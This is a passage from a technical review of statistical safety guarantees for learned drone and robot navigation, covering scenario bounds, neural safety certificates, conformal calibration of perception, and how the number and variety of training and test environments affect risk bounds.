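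Σ (N choose i) (1 − γ)ⁱ γᴺ⁻ⁱ − (1 − δ) = Σ (N choose j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ

The left-hand sum runs over i = K, …, N and gives the probability that at least K limits are valid. Subtracting 1 − δ from this sum leaves the error probability available for the sampling of environments. The right-hand sum runs over j = 0, …, N − K and is the usual binomial sum for N − K failures. Allowing for two invalid limits out of 300 raises the left-hand sum above 99.999%. The user can try every K and keep the lowest ε.

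In one benchmark, a drone moves through a grid of 4,096 positions towards a target while avoiding obstacles. Fifteen parameters describe how likely the wind is to push it off course in different parts of the grid. Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 300 sets of wind conditions for training and 300 for verification, with up to a million runs in each. They could guarantee, with 99% confidence, a success probability of at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of new conditions. If they had known the success probabilities exactly, 300 sets of conditions would have reduced the 2.7% to 1.5%.

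Both layers were accurate or conservative. The lowest true success probability among the sampled conditions was 0.711, very close to the guaranteed 0.71. In 1,000 fresh sets of conditions, the policy's success probability fell below 0.71 in only 0.3%. A user who wants a higher guaranteed performance can discard the worst conditions, but this raises the risk bound to 5.2% after discarding five and 7.5% after ten.

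A success probability of 0.71 is poor for a drone, even with a tight guarantee. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.29, or 31%. This drone also knew its position on the grid and used no camera.

Schnitzer and colleagues note, however, that the theorem works with any method that gives a lower limit, with known confidence, on the success probability in each environment, so it does not need a grid. A team could fly a vision-based policy 100 times in each of 300 simulated buildings. If no flight failed, the lower limit in each building would be 0.0001^(1/100), or 91.2%, and the team could claim at least this success rate in all but 2.7% of new buildings. Raising the limit to 99.1% would take 1,000 flights per building without a failure.

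### Neural safety certificates

Researchers also use scenarios to train *certificates*. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state of a vehicle, such as its position and velocity, so that an engineer can deduce safety from how the number changes. In the version for safety that Rickard and colleagues use, V is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. It may rise during a flight, but at each of the T steps the rise must be less than:

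( lowest V in the unsafe states − highest V in the starting states ) / T

Suppose V is at most −1 at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the flight has 100 steps, V must rise by less than 0.02 at each step. The total rise is then less than 2, so V stays below 1 and the vehicle can't reach an unsafe state.

Rickard and colleagues represent the certificate V with a neural network and train it on N sampled trajectories of a system whose controller is fixed. Their algorithm builds a compression set during training and normally adjusts the weights using only the trajectories in that set. When a trajectory outside the set has an equal or greater violation, and reducing it would require changing the weights in a conflicting direction, the algorithm uses that trajectory for the update and adds it to the set. The size of the final set gives a bound on the probability that a new trajectory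 violates the certificate's conditions, and therefore on the probability that it is unsafe.

If the finished certificate still violates its conditions on some trajectories, the algorithm can discard the compression set and train again on the rest. All discarded trajectories count towards the bound, so improving the fit this way raises the risk bound. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer could instead check the sampled trajectories directly for safety. That gives a bound without a certificate, and is simpler if the engineer needs only the bound. They want certificates mainly as a step towards designing controllers.

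Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use certificates to choose training states for a policy. They compute a strict and a lenient estimate of the region of safe states from sampled trajectories. A generative network produces new states between the two estimates, where safety is uncertain. The policy trains further from these states and then needs a new bound. They label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe because some requirements, such as a limit on average speed, do not depend on any single state.

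Other methods sample individual states instead of trajectories. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train a certificate V for systems with random disturbances. V must be at most 1 in the starting states, be at least β in the unsafe states, and decrease on average elsewhere until the vehicle reaches its goal. If these conditions hold everywhere and V is never negative, the vehicle reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, or 99% for β = 100.

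To check every state, Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. For larger systems, they sample states and train only the last layer of the network. This makes the problem a linear program, a simple kind of convex problem, so a scenario guarantee applies again. With 100 adjustable weights, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the simple convex formula requires about 2.3 million states. This is manageable because checking the conditions at a state takes only a calculation rather than a flight. Kong and colleagues report that their approach scales to at least ten dimensions.

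The ε in this guarantee limits the share of states, weighted by how the engineer sampled them, where the certificate's conditions may fail. These states could all lie in one doorway that the drone crosses on every flight, so an ε of 0.0001 does not mean that one flight in 10,000 is unsafe. The 99% success probability no longer follows if the conditions fail at any state the drone can reach.

Sampling states also leaves the surroundings fixed, because the engineer has to specify the unsafe states before training the certificate. A certificate for one warehouse therefore provides no guarantee for another with a different shelf layout. Sampling warehouses instead gives a bound that covers a new warehouse drawn from the same distribution.

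## Calibrating learned perception with conformal prediction

The methods described so far bound the risk of a complete policy, so a team that changes its planner needs a new bound. Calibration applies only to the perception network. The team leaves the network unchanged, measures its errors in environments where the true obstacle positions are known, and enlarges every detected obstacle by a margin that covers most of those errors. A conventional planner can then treat the enlarged obstacles as real. The approach does not suit a network that maps images directly to commands, because such a network produces no detected obstacles to enlarge.

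### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing the margin. The usual version is called *split* because it calibrates on data that played no part in training. For a detector that draws boxes around obstacles, it works as follows:

1. Draw N new environments from D and record where the obstacles are.
2. Give each environment one score, the smallest margin by which the boxes must grow to contain every obstacle.
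3. Sort the N scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an error rate ε and take the k-th score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. Enlarge every future box by that score.

The guarantee, known as *coverage*, is:

Pr[ score of a new environment ≤ k-th score ] ≥ 1 − ε

The proof uses only the ranking of the scores. If the environments are i.i.d., the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places among the old ones, so it is no higher than the k-th smallest old score with probability at least k/(N + 1). This bound holds however inaccurate the detector is, but an inaccurate detector gets high scores and therefore a large margin.

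With 400 environments and a 10% error rate, (N + 1)(1 − ε) is 401 × 0.9 = 360.9, so the margin is the 361st smallest score. The coverage is at least 361/401, or 90.02%. Using N instead of N + 1 would select the 360th score and guarantee only 89.8%. The correction matters more in small samples. With eight environments, the margin would have to be the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin can guarantee 90%.

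### Two kinds of coverage

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new environments. A team that calibrates once and flies for a year cares about the coverage for the set it drew.

If ties between scores have probability zero, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. In the example, the coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and it falls below 90% for almost half of all calibration sets. With 99% confidence, the coverage is at least 86.3%, so the error rate is at most 13.7%. A held-out test with 39 failures in 400 environments would give the same bound, because 39 of the 400 calibration scores lie above the margin.

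To guarantee a 10% error rate with 99% confidence, the team has to use the 374th score instead of the 361st. The gap between the two kinds of coverage is wider for the team with 40 scanned buildings. If that team uses its highest score, its average coverage is 40/41, or 97.6%, but the coverage it can claim with 99% confidence is 89.1%.

### Calibrating on recorded images

Calibrating on scores of individual images recorded during test flights would be simpler, but it fails for two reasons. First, a flight involves many images. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), for example, enlarges ellipsoids around obstacles, and its coverage statement applies to one new sample at a time. If each image has a 1% error rate and a flight uses 50 images, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 50%.

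The second reason is that the drone's choices determine what it sees. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this *closed-loop distribution shift* in *Perceive With Confidence*. Suppose a team calibrates on images from its drone's usual routes. The larger boxes push the planner onto different routes, where the drone sees the obstacles from new angles and the detector may make errors that the calibration never measured. Recalibrating on the new routes changes the margin, which changes the routes again.

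Dixit and colleagues solve both problems by giving each environment the score of its worst viewpoint:

score = the largest margin needed from any position in the environment

If the margin covers this score, the enlarged boxes contain every visible obstacle wherever the robot goes. The guarantee therefore holds for any route the planner chooses, and the team can retune or replace the planner without recalibrating.

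They compared this with calibrating on the average error across environments and positions, using two planner settings that differed in how strongly they favoured getting closer to the goal. In the table, a misdetection means that the robot's map marked part of an obstacle as free space at some point in the run.

| Calibration | Pull towards the goal | Runs with a collision | Runs with a misdetection |
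|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Normal | 14% | 54% |
| Average error | Ten times stronger | 2% | 64% |
| Worst error | Normal | 0% | 0% |
| Worst error | Ten times stronger | 0% | 2% |

The target error rate was 15%. Calibrating on the average error missed this target by a wide margin under both settings, and the resulting collision rate depended heavily on a planner setting that the calibration did not account for.

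### A walking robot among chairs

These experiments used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Its colour-and-depth camera had a 70-degree field of view and a range of one to five metres. An existing network, 3DETR, drew the boxes. Dixit and colleagues calibrated it in 400 simulated rooms, each 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs, and scored every room from the same 2,000 positions. For an error rate of 15% with 99% confidence, the margin was about 75 centimetres on every side of a box. Calibrating on the average error instead gave a margin of 5 centimetres.

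Adding 75 centimetres on every side of a chair blocks a large part of an 8-metre room, so the robot combines its detections over time. It keeps an area marked as occupied only if every detection so far has included it. This is safe as long as every enlarged detection contains the real chairs, because the overlap of the detections then contains them too. It would be dangerous if the guarantee covered only single images, because one bad image could permanently erase a chair from the map.

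The planner stays inside space the map marks as free and never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable. It treats hidden areas as unknown, which is necessary because the scores are based only on visible obstacles. If the planner works as intended and the robot's position is known, the robot can collide only in an environment where the margin is too small, so the collision risk is also at most 15%. This bound holds only for stationary obstacles.

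In 100 new simulated rooms, the calibrated robot never collided. The team then tested it in 30 layouts of real chairs, keeping the margin of about 73 centimetres from simulation. The robot was safe in 90% of the layouts, above the guaranteed 85%. With a margin based on average errors, which by then was 2 centimetres, it misjudged free space in every layout and hit a chair in half of them.

The real trials are encouraging, but they do not directly test the guarantee. Their layouts were not drawn from the calibration distribution, because they had four to eight chairs instead of one to five and some deliberately included narrow paths or hidden goals. The sample is also small. A robot that is safe in only 80% of layouts would complete at least 27 of 30 trials safely about 12% of the time.

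Calibration would be harder for a drone. The guarantee requires the worst error over all positions, which Dixit and colleagues approximate with the 2,000 positions their planner uses. A walking robot's camera stays at roughly the same height, while a drone also climbs, tilts and turns, so a team would have to score many more viewpoints per environment. The Go1 also moved at no more than 0.8 metres per second, which gave it time to combine several views before it reached a chair.

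### Maps that allow for several labels

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a wheeled robot that must stay 4 metres away from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. The robot's map divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a probability for every label. These probabilities are unreliable. In one case, the most likely label for a cell containing a person was "tree".

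The score for a calibration environment is again a worst case, 1 minus the lowest probability that the map gave to the true label across all cells, times and paths. If the calibrated score is 0.9, the robot keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.1 and stays at least the largest distance away that any of them requires. For the misjudged cell, it kept "tree", "person" and "free space", so it stayed 4 metres away. If these distances leave no route to the goal, the robot explores until better views rule out some of the labels.

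The team calibrated on 50 environments and tested on 61, with these results:

| Target success rate | True label always kept | Mission success | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 98% | 74.7 m |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 71.7 m |
| 85% | 87% | 95% | 69.7 m |
| None (most likely label only) | 10% | 66% | 48.9 m |

The calibrated robot completed far more missions than one that used the most likely label, but its paths were at least 40% longer. It also exceeded the target success rate, since a wrong label in a distant cell does no harm.

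The targets overstate the guarantee. It holds with only 90% confidence, and 50 environments are too few for a 95% target with 99% confidence, which requires at least 90. The worst case should also be taken over every possible path, but the calibration used only ten per environment. When Sundarsingh and colleagues varied this number from one to 20, the share of environments where the map kept every true label stayed close to the 90% target. They warn that this result may be specific to their setting.

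### When other agents react to the robot

Taking the worst viewpoint works because obstacles such as chairs don't move. A pedestrian, however, may step back when a drone approaches. A larger safety margin changes the drone's path, which changes how the pedestrian moves, so trajectories recorded under the old policy no longer represent how pedestrians will move under the new one.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, change the policy in small steps. They start with a margin large enough to be safe, run the policy many times and calculate the margin q that would have been enough. Before each change of policy, they add an allowance for how much the other agents might react to it. If r is the current margin and q is smaller, the new margin is:

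(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

Here κ (kappa) limits how far the others' paths can shift for each metre by which the margin changes, and it must be below 1. Suppose the current margin is 2 metres, the runs show that 0.8 would have been enough, and κ is 0.5. The new margin is (0.8 + 1) / 1.5 = 1.2 metres. Shrinking the margin by 0.8 metres could make the pedestrian deviate by up to 0.4 metres more, which would raise the margin needed to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 metres.

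In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres and the pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate of 90%. Without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. Calibrating only once gave a smaller margin of about 0.54 metres, and coverage also collapsed.

κ is hard to find because it requires a limit on how strongly people react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from data, but an estimate that is too low would make the margin unsafe. They also report that their guarantees held for a simulated quadcopter flying among five others, with κ at 0.6. That value is low enough for the safety result but above the limit of one third for their proof that the margin stabilizes. In both studies, calibration covers repeated runs of a given scenario, so it would not by itself support a claim about a new building.

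### Safe robots that go nowhere

A large margin can close off every route, and a drone that then stays put still satisfies the guarantee. A margin of 73 centimetres on both sides shrinks a 1.8-metre gap to about 35 centimetres and closes a 1.4-metre gap completely.

Fine-tuning the detector can reduce the margin, but it uses up environments that could have served for calibration. Dixit and colleagues divided 400 simulated rooms between the two in different ways:

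| Rooms for fine-tuning | Rooms for calibration | Margin | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

The robot did not collide under any of these splits, so the only effect of the extra margin in the last row was fewer completed missions. That margin is large because the calibration set is small. A 15% error rate at 99% confidence allows 18 scores to exceed the margin with 200 rooms but only six with 100, so with 100 rooms the margin has to be close to the worst score.

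Objects that the detector misses also make large margins necessary. If it draws no box around a branch, a neighbouring box has to grow until it reaches the branch, which may require a margin of several metres. No margin is enough if there are no other boxes. If this happens in more environments than the error rate allows, the team needs a better detector before it can calibrate.

Calibrating a different score can provide assurance about reaching the goal. In *CPNAV*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this for a robot that searches for objects such as a bed, using a vision-language model to rate possible moves. They find a successful path in each of 500 calibration episodes and record the lowest rating among its moves. The threshold calibrated from these ratings guarantees, with a chosen probability (70% in their simulations), that a successful path will remain among the robot's options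 in a new episode. However, the robot might not take that path, and the calibration provides no bound on collisions.

Testing the whole policy on held-out environments usually gives a tighter bound on collisions. The 100 simulated rooms without a collision would alone support a bound of 4.5% with 99% confidence, compared with the 15% from calibration. But that bound would apply only to the planner used in the test. Calibration is better for a team that expects to change its planner often or wants to use one detector on several robots.

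### The connection with the scenario approach

Conformal prediction and the scenario approach come from different fields, but Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, prove that the first reduces to a simple case of the second. The proof treats the margin as a design with one adjustable number, g:

1. Each sampled environment requires g to be at least as large as its score.
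2. The engineer discards the k environments with the highest scores and picks the smallest g that satisfies the rest. This is the score in place N − k, the same one that conformal prediction selects for a suitable error rate.
3. The problem is convex, because any g above an acceptable one is also acceptable. A version of the scenario theorem that allows for discarded samples therefore applies, and its risk bound is the one that binomial tail inversion gives for k failures in N flights.
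4. Conformal prediction gives a beta distribution for the coverage, and a standard identity turns its lower tail into the same binomial sum.

In the example with 400 environments, discarding the 39 highest scores leaves the 361st lowest as the margin, and the scenario theorem gives the same 13.7%. Neither method can therefore give a stronger guarantee than the other from the same scores.

Lin and Bansal apply both methods to neural reachable tubes. In their collision-avoidance example, the tube is the set of states from which a crash will eventually happen whatever the vehicles do. Calculating it exactly is impractical beyond about five dimensions, so a neural network approximates it. The states outside the approximate tube are the claimed safe set. Lin and Bansal test this set by drawing random states from it, simulating each one and counting the failures. For three simulated cars, 731 of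 3,684,118 states led to a collision, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the set is safe. The samples varied the starting states of the same three cars, not the environment.

The general proof by Lin and Bansal goes only from conformal prediction to the scenario approach. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, also go the other way and recover well-known scenario bounds by choosing a suitable conformal score. A later paper with almost the same title, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends this work to sample-discarding design methods and presents the extension mainly as a new interpretation rather than a stronger bound.

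Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticize Lin and Bansal for deriving the error rate from the number of failures they observe, when the conformal theorem requires choosing it before seeing the data. They add that when each outcome is simply safe or unsafe, conformal prediction can achieve its coverage by sometimes predicting "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but gives no information about the risk. They recommend binomial confidence intervals instead. Dixit and colleagues avoid the first problem by choosing their error rate in advance.

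The objection applies more to the argument than to the resulting number. Lin and Bansal's formula is binomial tail inversion, which is valid for an observed number of failures if the engineer fixed the claimed safe set before sampling. If the engineer tries many candidate sets on the same samples and keeps the largest that passes, δ needs a Bonferroni correction. Lin and Bansal set δ to 10⁻¹⁶ in their case studies, so even after a million candidates the chance of a false bound would be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

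## Deciding how many training environments to use and how varied they should be

Collecting more environments may lower the policy's true risk by providing more to learn from in training. It can also bring the bound closer to the true risk, even if the policy stays the same, because the bound is then based on more independent evidence. In the wheeled-vehicle study by Majumdar and colleagues, for example, a hundredfold increase in courses almost halved the bound but hardly changed the true collision rate.

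A failure bound can be high because the policy is poor or because it was tested in too few environments. If a policy fails in 10% of new environments and its bound is 11%, more test flights will barely lower the bound, and the team needs a better policy. If it fails in 0.1% and its bound is 4.5%, the policy may already be good enough, and the team needs more test flights. Held-out testing separates the two causes because each environment is used for either training or certification. PAC-Bayes and Pick-to-Learn use the same environments for both, so it is harder to tell why a bound improved.

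### How fast the bound falls

The table gives the risk bound at δ = 0.01 when the final policy has no failures in the environments that count as evidence. For Pick-to-Learn, these are the environments it leaves out of its training set.

| Method | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing | 4.5% | 0.46% | 0.046% |
| Pick-to-Learn, training set empty | 6.2% | 0.65% | 0.065% |
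| PAC-Bayes, KL divergence of 0 | 7.3% | 0.87% | 0.10% |
| PAC-Bayes, one policy chosen out of 50 | 10.9% | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| Pick-to-Learn, 10 environments in the training set | 23% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Conformal prediction gives the same figures as held-out testing if the margin is set to the highest calibration score. The convex scenario bound with one adjustable number also gives these figures.

The first three rows describe a policy chosen and trained without the N environments, and held-out testing gives the tightest bound for it. In the other two rows, the environments were also used to choose or train the policy. This may be worth a looser bound if it makes the policy much better.

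With no failures, the held-out bound falls in proportion to 1/N. Taking logs of (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ gives −N ln(1 − ε) = ln(1/δ). For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε, so the bound is about ln(1/δ)/N, or 4.6/N at 99% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound falls slightly more slowly because its penalty contains ln(2√N/δ), which grows from 7.6 to 9.9 across the table.

The last row is optimistic because it is calculated as if ten training environments were enough however large the pool is, and a larger pool will usually contain more cases where the policy fails. If the training set grew in proportion, from 10 out of 1,000 to 100 out of 10,000, the bound from Paccagnan and colleagues' equation would fall only from 2.5% to 1.4%.

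The same thing happens in held-out testing when the policy sometimes fails. For a policy with a failure rate p and a large N, the 99% bound is roughly:

ε ≈ p + 2.33 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many environments. If a policy fails in 2% of its test environments, the exact binomial bound on its failure rate is 8.1% for 2 failures in 100, 3.3% for 20 in 1,000 and 2.35% for 200 in 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 environments lowers the bound by less than one percentage point, and more tests at the same failure rate would never bring it below 2%.

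### How fast the policy improves

The most direct evidence on how many training environments to use comes from ground robots. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people steering small sidewalk robots over the internet. The cleaned data covered 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries. They trained 21 versions of one camera-based policy, varying the number of locations separately from the hours recorded at each. They then drove every version three times along routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana.

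Recording at more locations raised the success rate, even with the total fixed at 128 hours. Failures fell in proportion to n^(−0.229), where n is the number of locations, so doubling n cut them by about 15%. Extra hours at the same locations barely helped, and their benefit seemed to run out by two hours per location.

If this trend continued, halving the failure rate would take about 21 times as many training locations, and cutting it to a tenth would take about 23,000 times as many. By contrast, if a policy never fails in testing, using ten times as many test environments cuts the upper bound on its failure rate to a tenth. A team that wants a much safer policy will probably need a better training method or sensor as well as more training locations.

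The exponent may not apply to drones, since Suomela and colleagues leave aerial robots to future work. They tested in only four places. Their main policy most often failed by leaving the route, for instance by taking a wrong turn, and a bound on collisions would not cover those failures. The choice of training locations also mattered. Policies trained on one set of eight got stuck spinning in circles on the Kenyan route, and the problem disappeared when the team added more locations.

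Varied data from other locations can still help more than a small amount of local data. A policy trained on 3,600 hours from 153 other locations needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 metres on the test routes. Policies trained only on 25 hours from each test location needed 1.86. Combining both kinds of data reduced the rate to 0.67.

Other studies also find improvement with diminishing returns. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised a robot's success rate under changed camera viewpoints from 27% to 43%, removing only about a fifth of the failures. In *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020), agents learning to explore scanned buildings already did well after training in 10 of them. Training in 20 and then 40 buildings brought steady but modest gains, and the area the agents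 covered soon levelled off.

Longer training does not replace new environments. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) tested a racing drone on 40 tracks it had not trained on and found no significant gain in generalisation from training beyond 500 million steps.

Training can require fewer places if the robot does more varied things in each. In *Less Is More* (2026), a navigation policy trained on five missions with extra computed paths performed about as well as one trained on 41 missions without them. The extra paths do not reduce the data needed for certification, because they cross the same five places and so do not add independent missions.

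*AirDreamer* (2026) is a counterexample to the general pattern. It kept all static obstacles in the same positions while training a drone and reports no overfitting in its evaluations. A fixed layout can contain many different local arrangements of obstacles, which may be enough variety if the drone approaches them from many directions. A team can't rely on this without testing in new layouts.

### Four levels of randomness

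Varying the training environments changes what the policy learns and what a bound covers. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) compared several degrees of variety, training depth-based quadrotor policies with a method modelled on DreamerV3. The method first trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next depth images and vehicle states, and then trains the policy on those predictions.

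All training took place in a simulated room of 16 by 7 by 7 metres with five upright panels. In the first version, the panels never moved. The second version used one of five fixed layouts for each flight. The third placed the panels using a *Sobol sequence*, a list of points designed to cover a space more evenly than random points. The fourth placed every panel independently at random. Start and goal positions varied in all four.

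The team tested each policy for 200 flights per setting, including an unseen layout with ten randomly placed panels.

| Panels in training | Success in own training setting | Success with five random panels | Success with ten panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.5% | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Sobol sequence | 92.5% | 89.5% | 72.0% |
| Independent random positions | 88.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% |

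The policy that succeeded most often in its own setting performed worst elsewhere. Training on five layouts was enough to handle five panels in new positions, but it gave almost no advantage over training on a single layout when the number of panels doubled.

Training with the most randomness did not produce the best policy for ten panels. Zanatta and colleagues suggest that maximal randomness makes it harder for training to settle on a good policy. The data are too limited to confirm this. With 200 independent flights per policy, the gap between 72% and 67% is about one standard error, and the result comes from a single evaluated training run. These two policies differ from the two trained on fixed layouts by much more than chance in the flights would explain.

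The same data show how variety affects a bound. The fixed-layout policy failed once in 200 flights in its own setting, which gives a 99% confidence upper bound of 3.3% on its failure rate. The policy trained on independent random positions failed 24 times in its own setting, for a bound of 18.4%. The second bound is weaker but covers every layout the random generator can produce, while the first covers only new start and goal positions in one room. Choosing the policy with the smaller bound would therefore mean choosing the one that is less safe in new rooms.

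An engineer can train on layouts with Sobol positions but should test on independently drawn layouts when computing a binomial bound. The bound assumes independence, and a Sobol sequence is designed to spread its points out, so each position depends on the others.

The team also flew the policies on a real quadrotor in an L-shaped corridor with industrial obstacles. The fixed-layout policy failed all three of its flights, while each of the other policies succeeded in all three. This supports the simulation results, but the flights tested the policies in only one new environment.

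### Wider ranges of speed and hardware

Training can vary commanded speed as well as obstacle layout. *ClearNav* widened the range of commanded speeds from 1–5 to 0.5–10 metres per second and added three new reward terms. Across its 18 test scenarios, with 5 to 80 obstacles in arenas 10 to 25 metres wide, the new policy averaged 3.39 metres per second, compared with 2.24 for the older one, and collided in 2.9% of flights instead of 8.2%.

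*ClearNav* credits most of the extra speed to the wider range of training speeds, but it doesn't measure how much that range contributed to safety, because no experiment changed the range alone. A separate control experiment compared two policies that differed only in the reward term that penalises fast flight near obstacles. Both were commanded to fly at the same speeds, between 2 and 4 metres per second. Over 512 paired flights in four scenarios, adding the term reduced the collision rate from 8.4% to 2.6%. This term alone can therefore produce a reduction of about the same size.

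Training can also vary the drone itself. Randomising the properties of a simulator during training is called *domain randomisation*. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested it on racing drones with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the larger one, and its motors spin about 50% faster.

For each drone size, the team trained specialist policies with random changes of up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% in the drone's measured properties. They also trained a general policy on much wider ranges that included both sizes. Each specialist was tested only on the size it was trained for. The table gives the crash rate in 1,000 simulated flights and the average number of gates passed in a flight of up to 12 seconds.

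| Variation in training | 3-inch: crashes | 3-inch: gates | 5-inch: crashes | 5-inch: gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 46 | 2.0% | 59 |
| Up to 10% | 0.3% | 46 | 1.5% | 55 |
| Up to 20% | 0.0% | 43 | 0.3% | 58 |
| Up to 30% | 0.0% | 41 | 0.1% | 49 |
| Both sizes | 5.4% | 40 | 1.2% | 52 |

A moderate amount of variation in training made the drones safer and somewhat slower. A general policy trained on both drone sizes crashed the 3-inch drone much more often than any specialist for that size did. On the 5-inch drone, it crashed less often than the two specialists trained with the least variation. But each specialist crashed in at least 99.8% of flights on the size it wasn't trained for.

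Too little variation in training hurt performance in real flights. The 3-inch specialist trained without any passed only five to seven gates, while the one trained with 10% variation passed 38 or 39 and the general policy passed 31. Each policy made just three flights per drone. The policies received their position from an external tracking system instead of a camera, so the results cover variation in flight mechanics but not in images.

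An engineer should therefore vary the training environments over at least the range expected in use, then test whether widening it further helps. The best training range may differ from the environment distribution, but the certification environments must match that distribution.

### An average can hide a dangerous type

A broad environment distribution often contains a few recognisable types, and the average risk may be a poor guide to the risk in the rarest type. Suppose 95% of a drone's courses are open and 5% are dense. If the policy never fails on open courses but fails on one dense course in five, its average risk is 0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 20% = 1%.

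A test on 1,000 random courses would include about 50 dense ones and produce about ten failures. The 99% bound on the average risk would then be 2.0%. This bound is correct for an operator whose courses come in these proportions, but one who flies only dense courses will see a failure rate ten times as high as the bound.

A bound on the average does imply a weak bound for each type. If a type makes up a share s of the distribution, its risk is at most:

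risk for the type ≤ ε / s

In the example, this is 2.0% / 0.05 = 40%. Even 1,000 flights without a failure, which give a bound of 0.46%, would only limit the risk on dense courses to 9.2%.

Published results show large differences between environment types. *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone on 600 maps and tested it at four tree densities, with 30 flights at each and a goal 60 metres ahead. The average distance flown fell from 64 metres with one tree per 80 square metres to 40 metres with one per 25 square metres. Reporting only the average across the four densities, 55 metres, would hide the drop in dense forest.

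Speed can also define a type. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, flew one policy in simulation at several maximum speeds. It crashed in 8 of 1,000 flights at 1 metre per second and in 110 of 1,000 at 6 metres per second. A collision bound that mixes these speeds therefore depends heavily on how often the operator flies fast.

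In the *ClearNav* suite, the new policy's mean collision rate was 2.9%, but it had no collisions in some scenarios and collided in 10.9% of flights in "Tight Cluster". The older policy collided in 8.6% of flights in that scenario, even though its average was much worse. The difference is only three collisions in 128 flights, so it may be due to chance, but the average doesn't show that the new policy's advantage might disappear there.

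### The cost of a bound for each type

The remedy is to test each type of environment separately and give each its own bound. The engineer has to define the types before the test, because searching the failures afterwards for the worst-looking group means trying many groups, which needs a statistical correction, just as choosing the best of many checkpoints does.

For two types of course and an overall confidence of 99%, the Bonferroni correction gives each type δ = 0.005. Bounding the failure rate for each type at 1% then requires 528 courses of each type without a failure, or 1,056 in all, compared with 459 to bound the average failure rate.

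This assumes the engineer can request dense courses. If courses arrive at random and only 5% are dense, finding 528 dense ones requires drawing about 10,560 courses. With a generator, the engineer can produce dense courses directly. A team that works with real sites can sort its list of sites by type, then draw at random within each type.

The number of environments needed per scenario grows slowly with the number of scenarios, but the total grows quickly. Separate 1% bounds on the failure rate for 18 scenarios would need 746 environments each, or 13,428 in all. *ClearNav* used 16 scenes per scenario. If those scenes were drawn independently, a scenario with no failures would have a bound of 25%, or 37% after correcting for all 18 scenarios. The suite is useful for finding weak spots but much too small to certify each scenario.

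The risk limit can differ between types of course. If the operator accepts a 5% risk on dense courses and 1% on open ones, the test requires 104 dense and 528 open courses, all flown without a failure. The average risk is then at most 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%.

Separate bounds also help when the future mix is uncertain. If the risk is at most 1% for each type, it is at most 1% for any mix of them, including a season in which every job is in dense forest. This holds only if the courses within each type still resemble the ones in the test.

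### Curricula and hard cases

Training often works better when the environments do not follow the deployment distribution. If 5% of deployment courses are dense and training samples at random from that distribution, 95% of training flights are on courses that the policy may already handle. Two common remedies are a *curriculum*, which starts with easy environments and introduces harder ones as the policy improves, and *hard-case mining*, which finds environments where the policy fails and trains on them more often.

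Dutta and colleagues used a curriculum with three regions, one containing pillars, one angled panels and one long walls. Training began in the pillar region and gradually mixed in flights from the other two. The team wanted the policy to learn more general strategies instead of memorising its surroundings.

Davies and Sagoo (2025) argue in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments* that raising the complexity step by step could also make a drone's learned behaviour easier to verify. It may make the behaviour more predictable, but a statistical bound still requires a valid sample. The environments in a curriculum are not a valid sample because they overrepresent whatever the curriculum is designed to teach, and because the choice of each new environment can depend on how the policy did in earlier ones.

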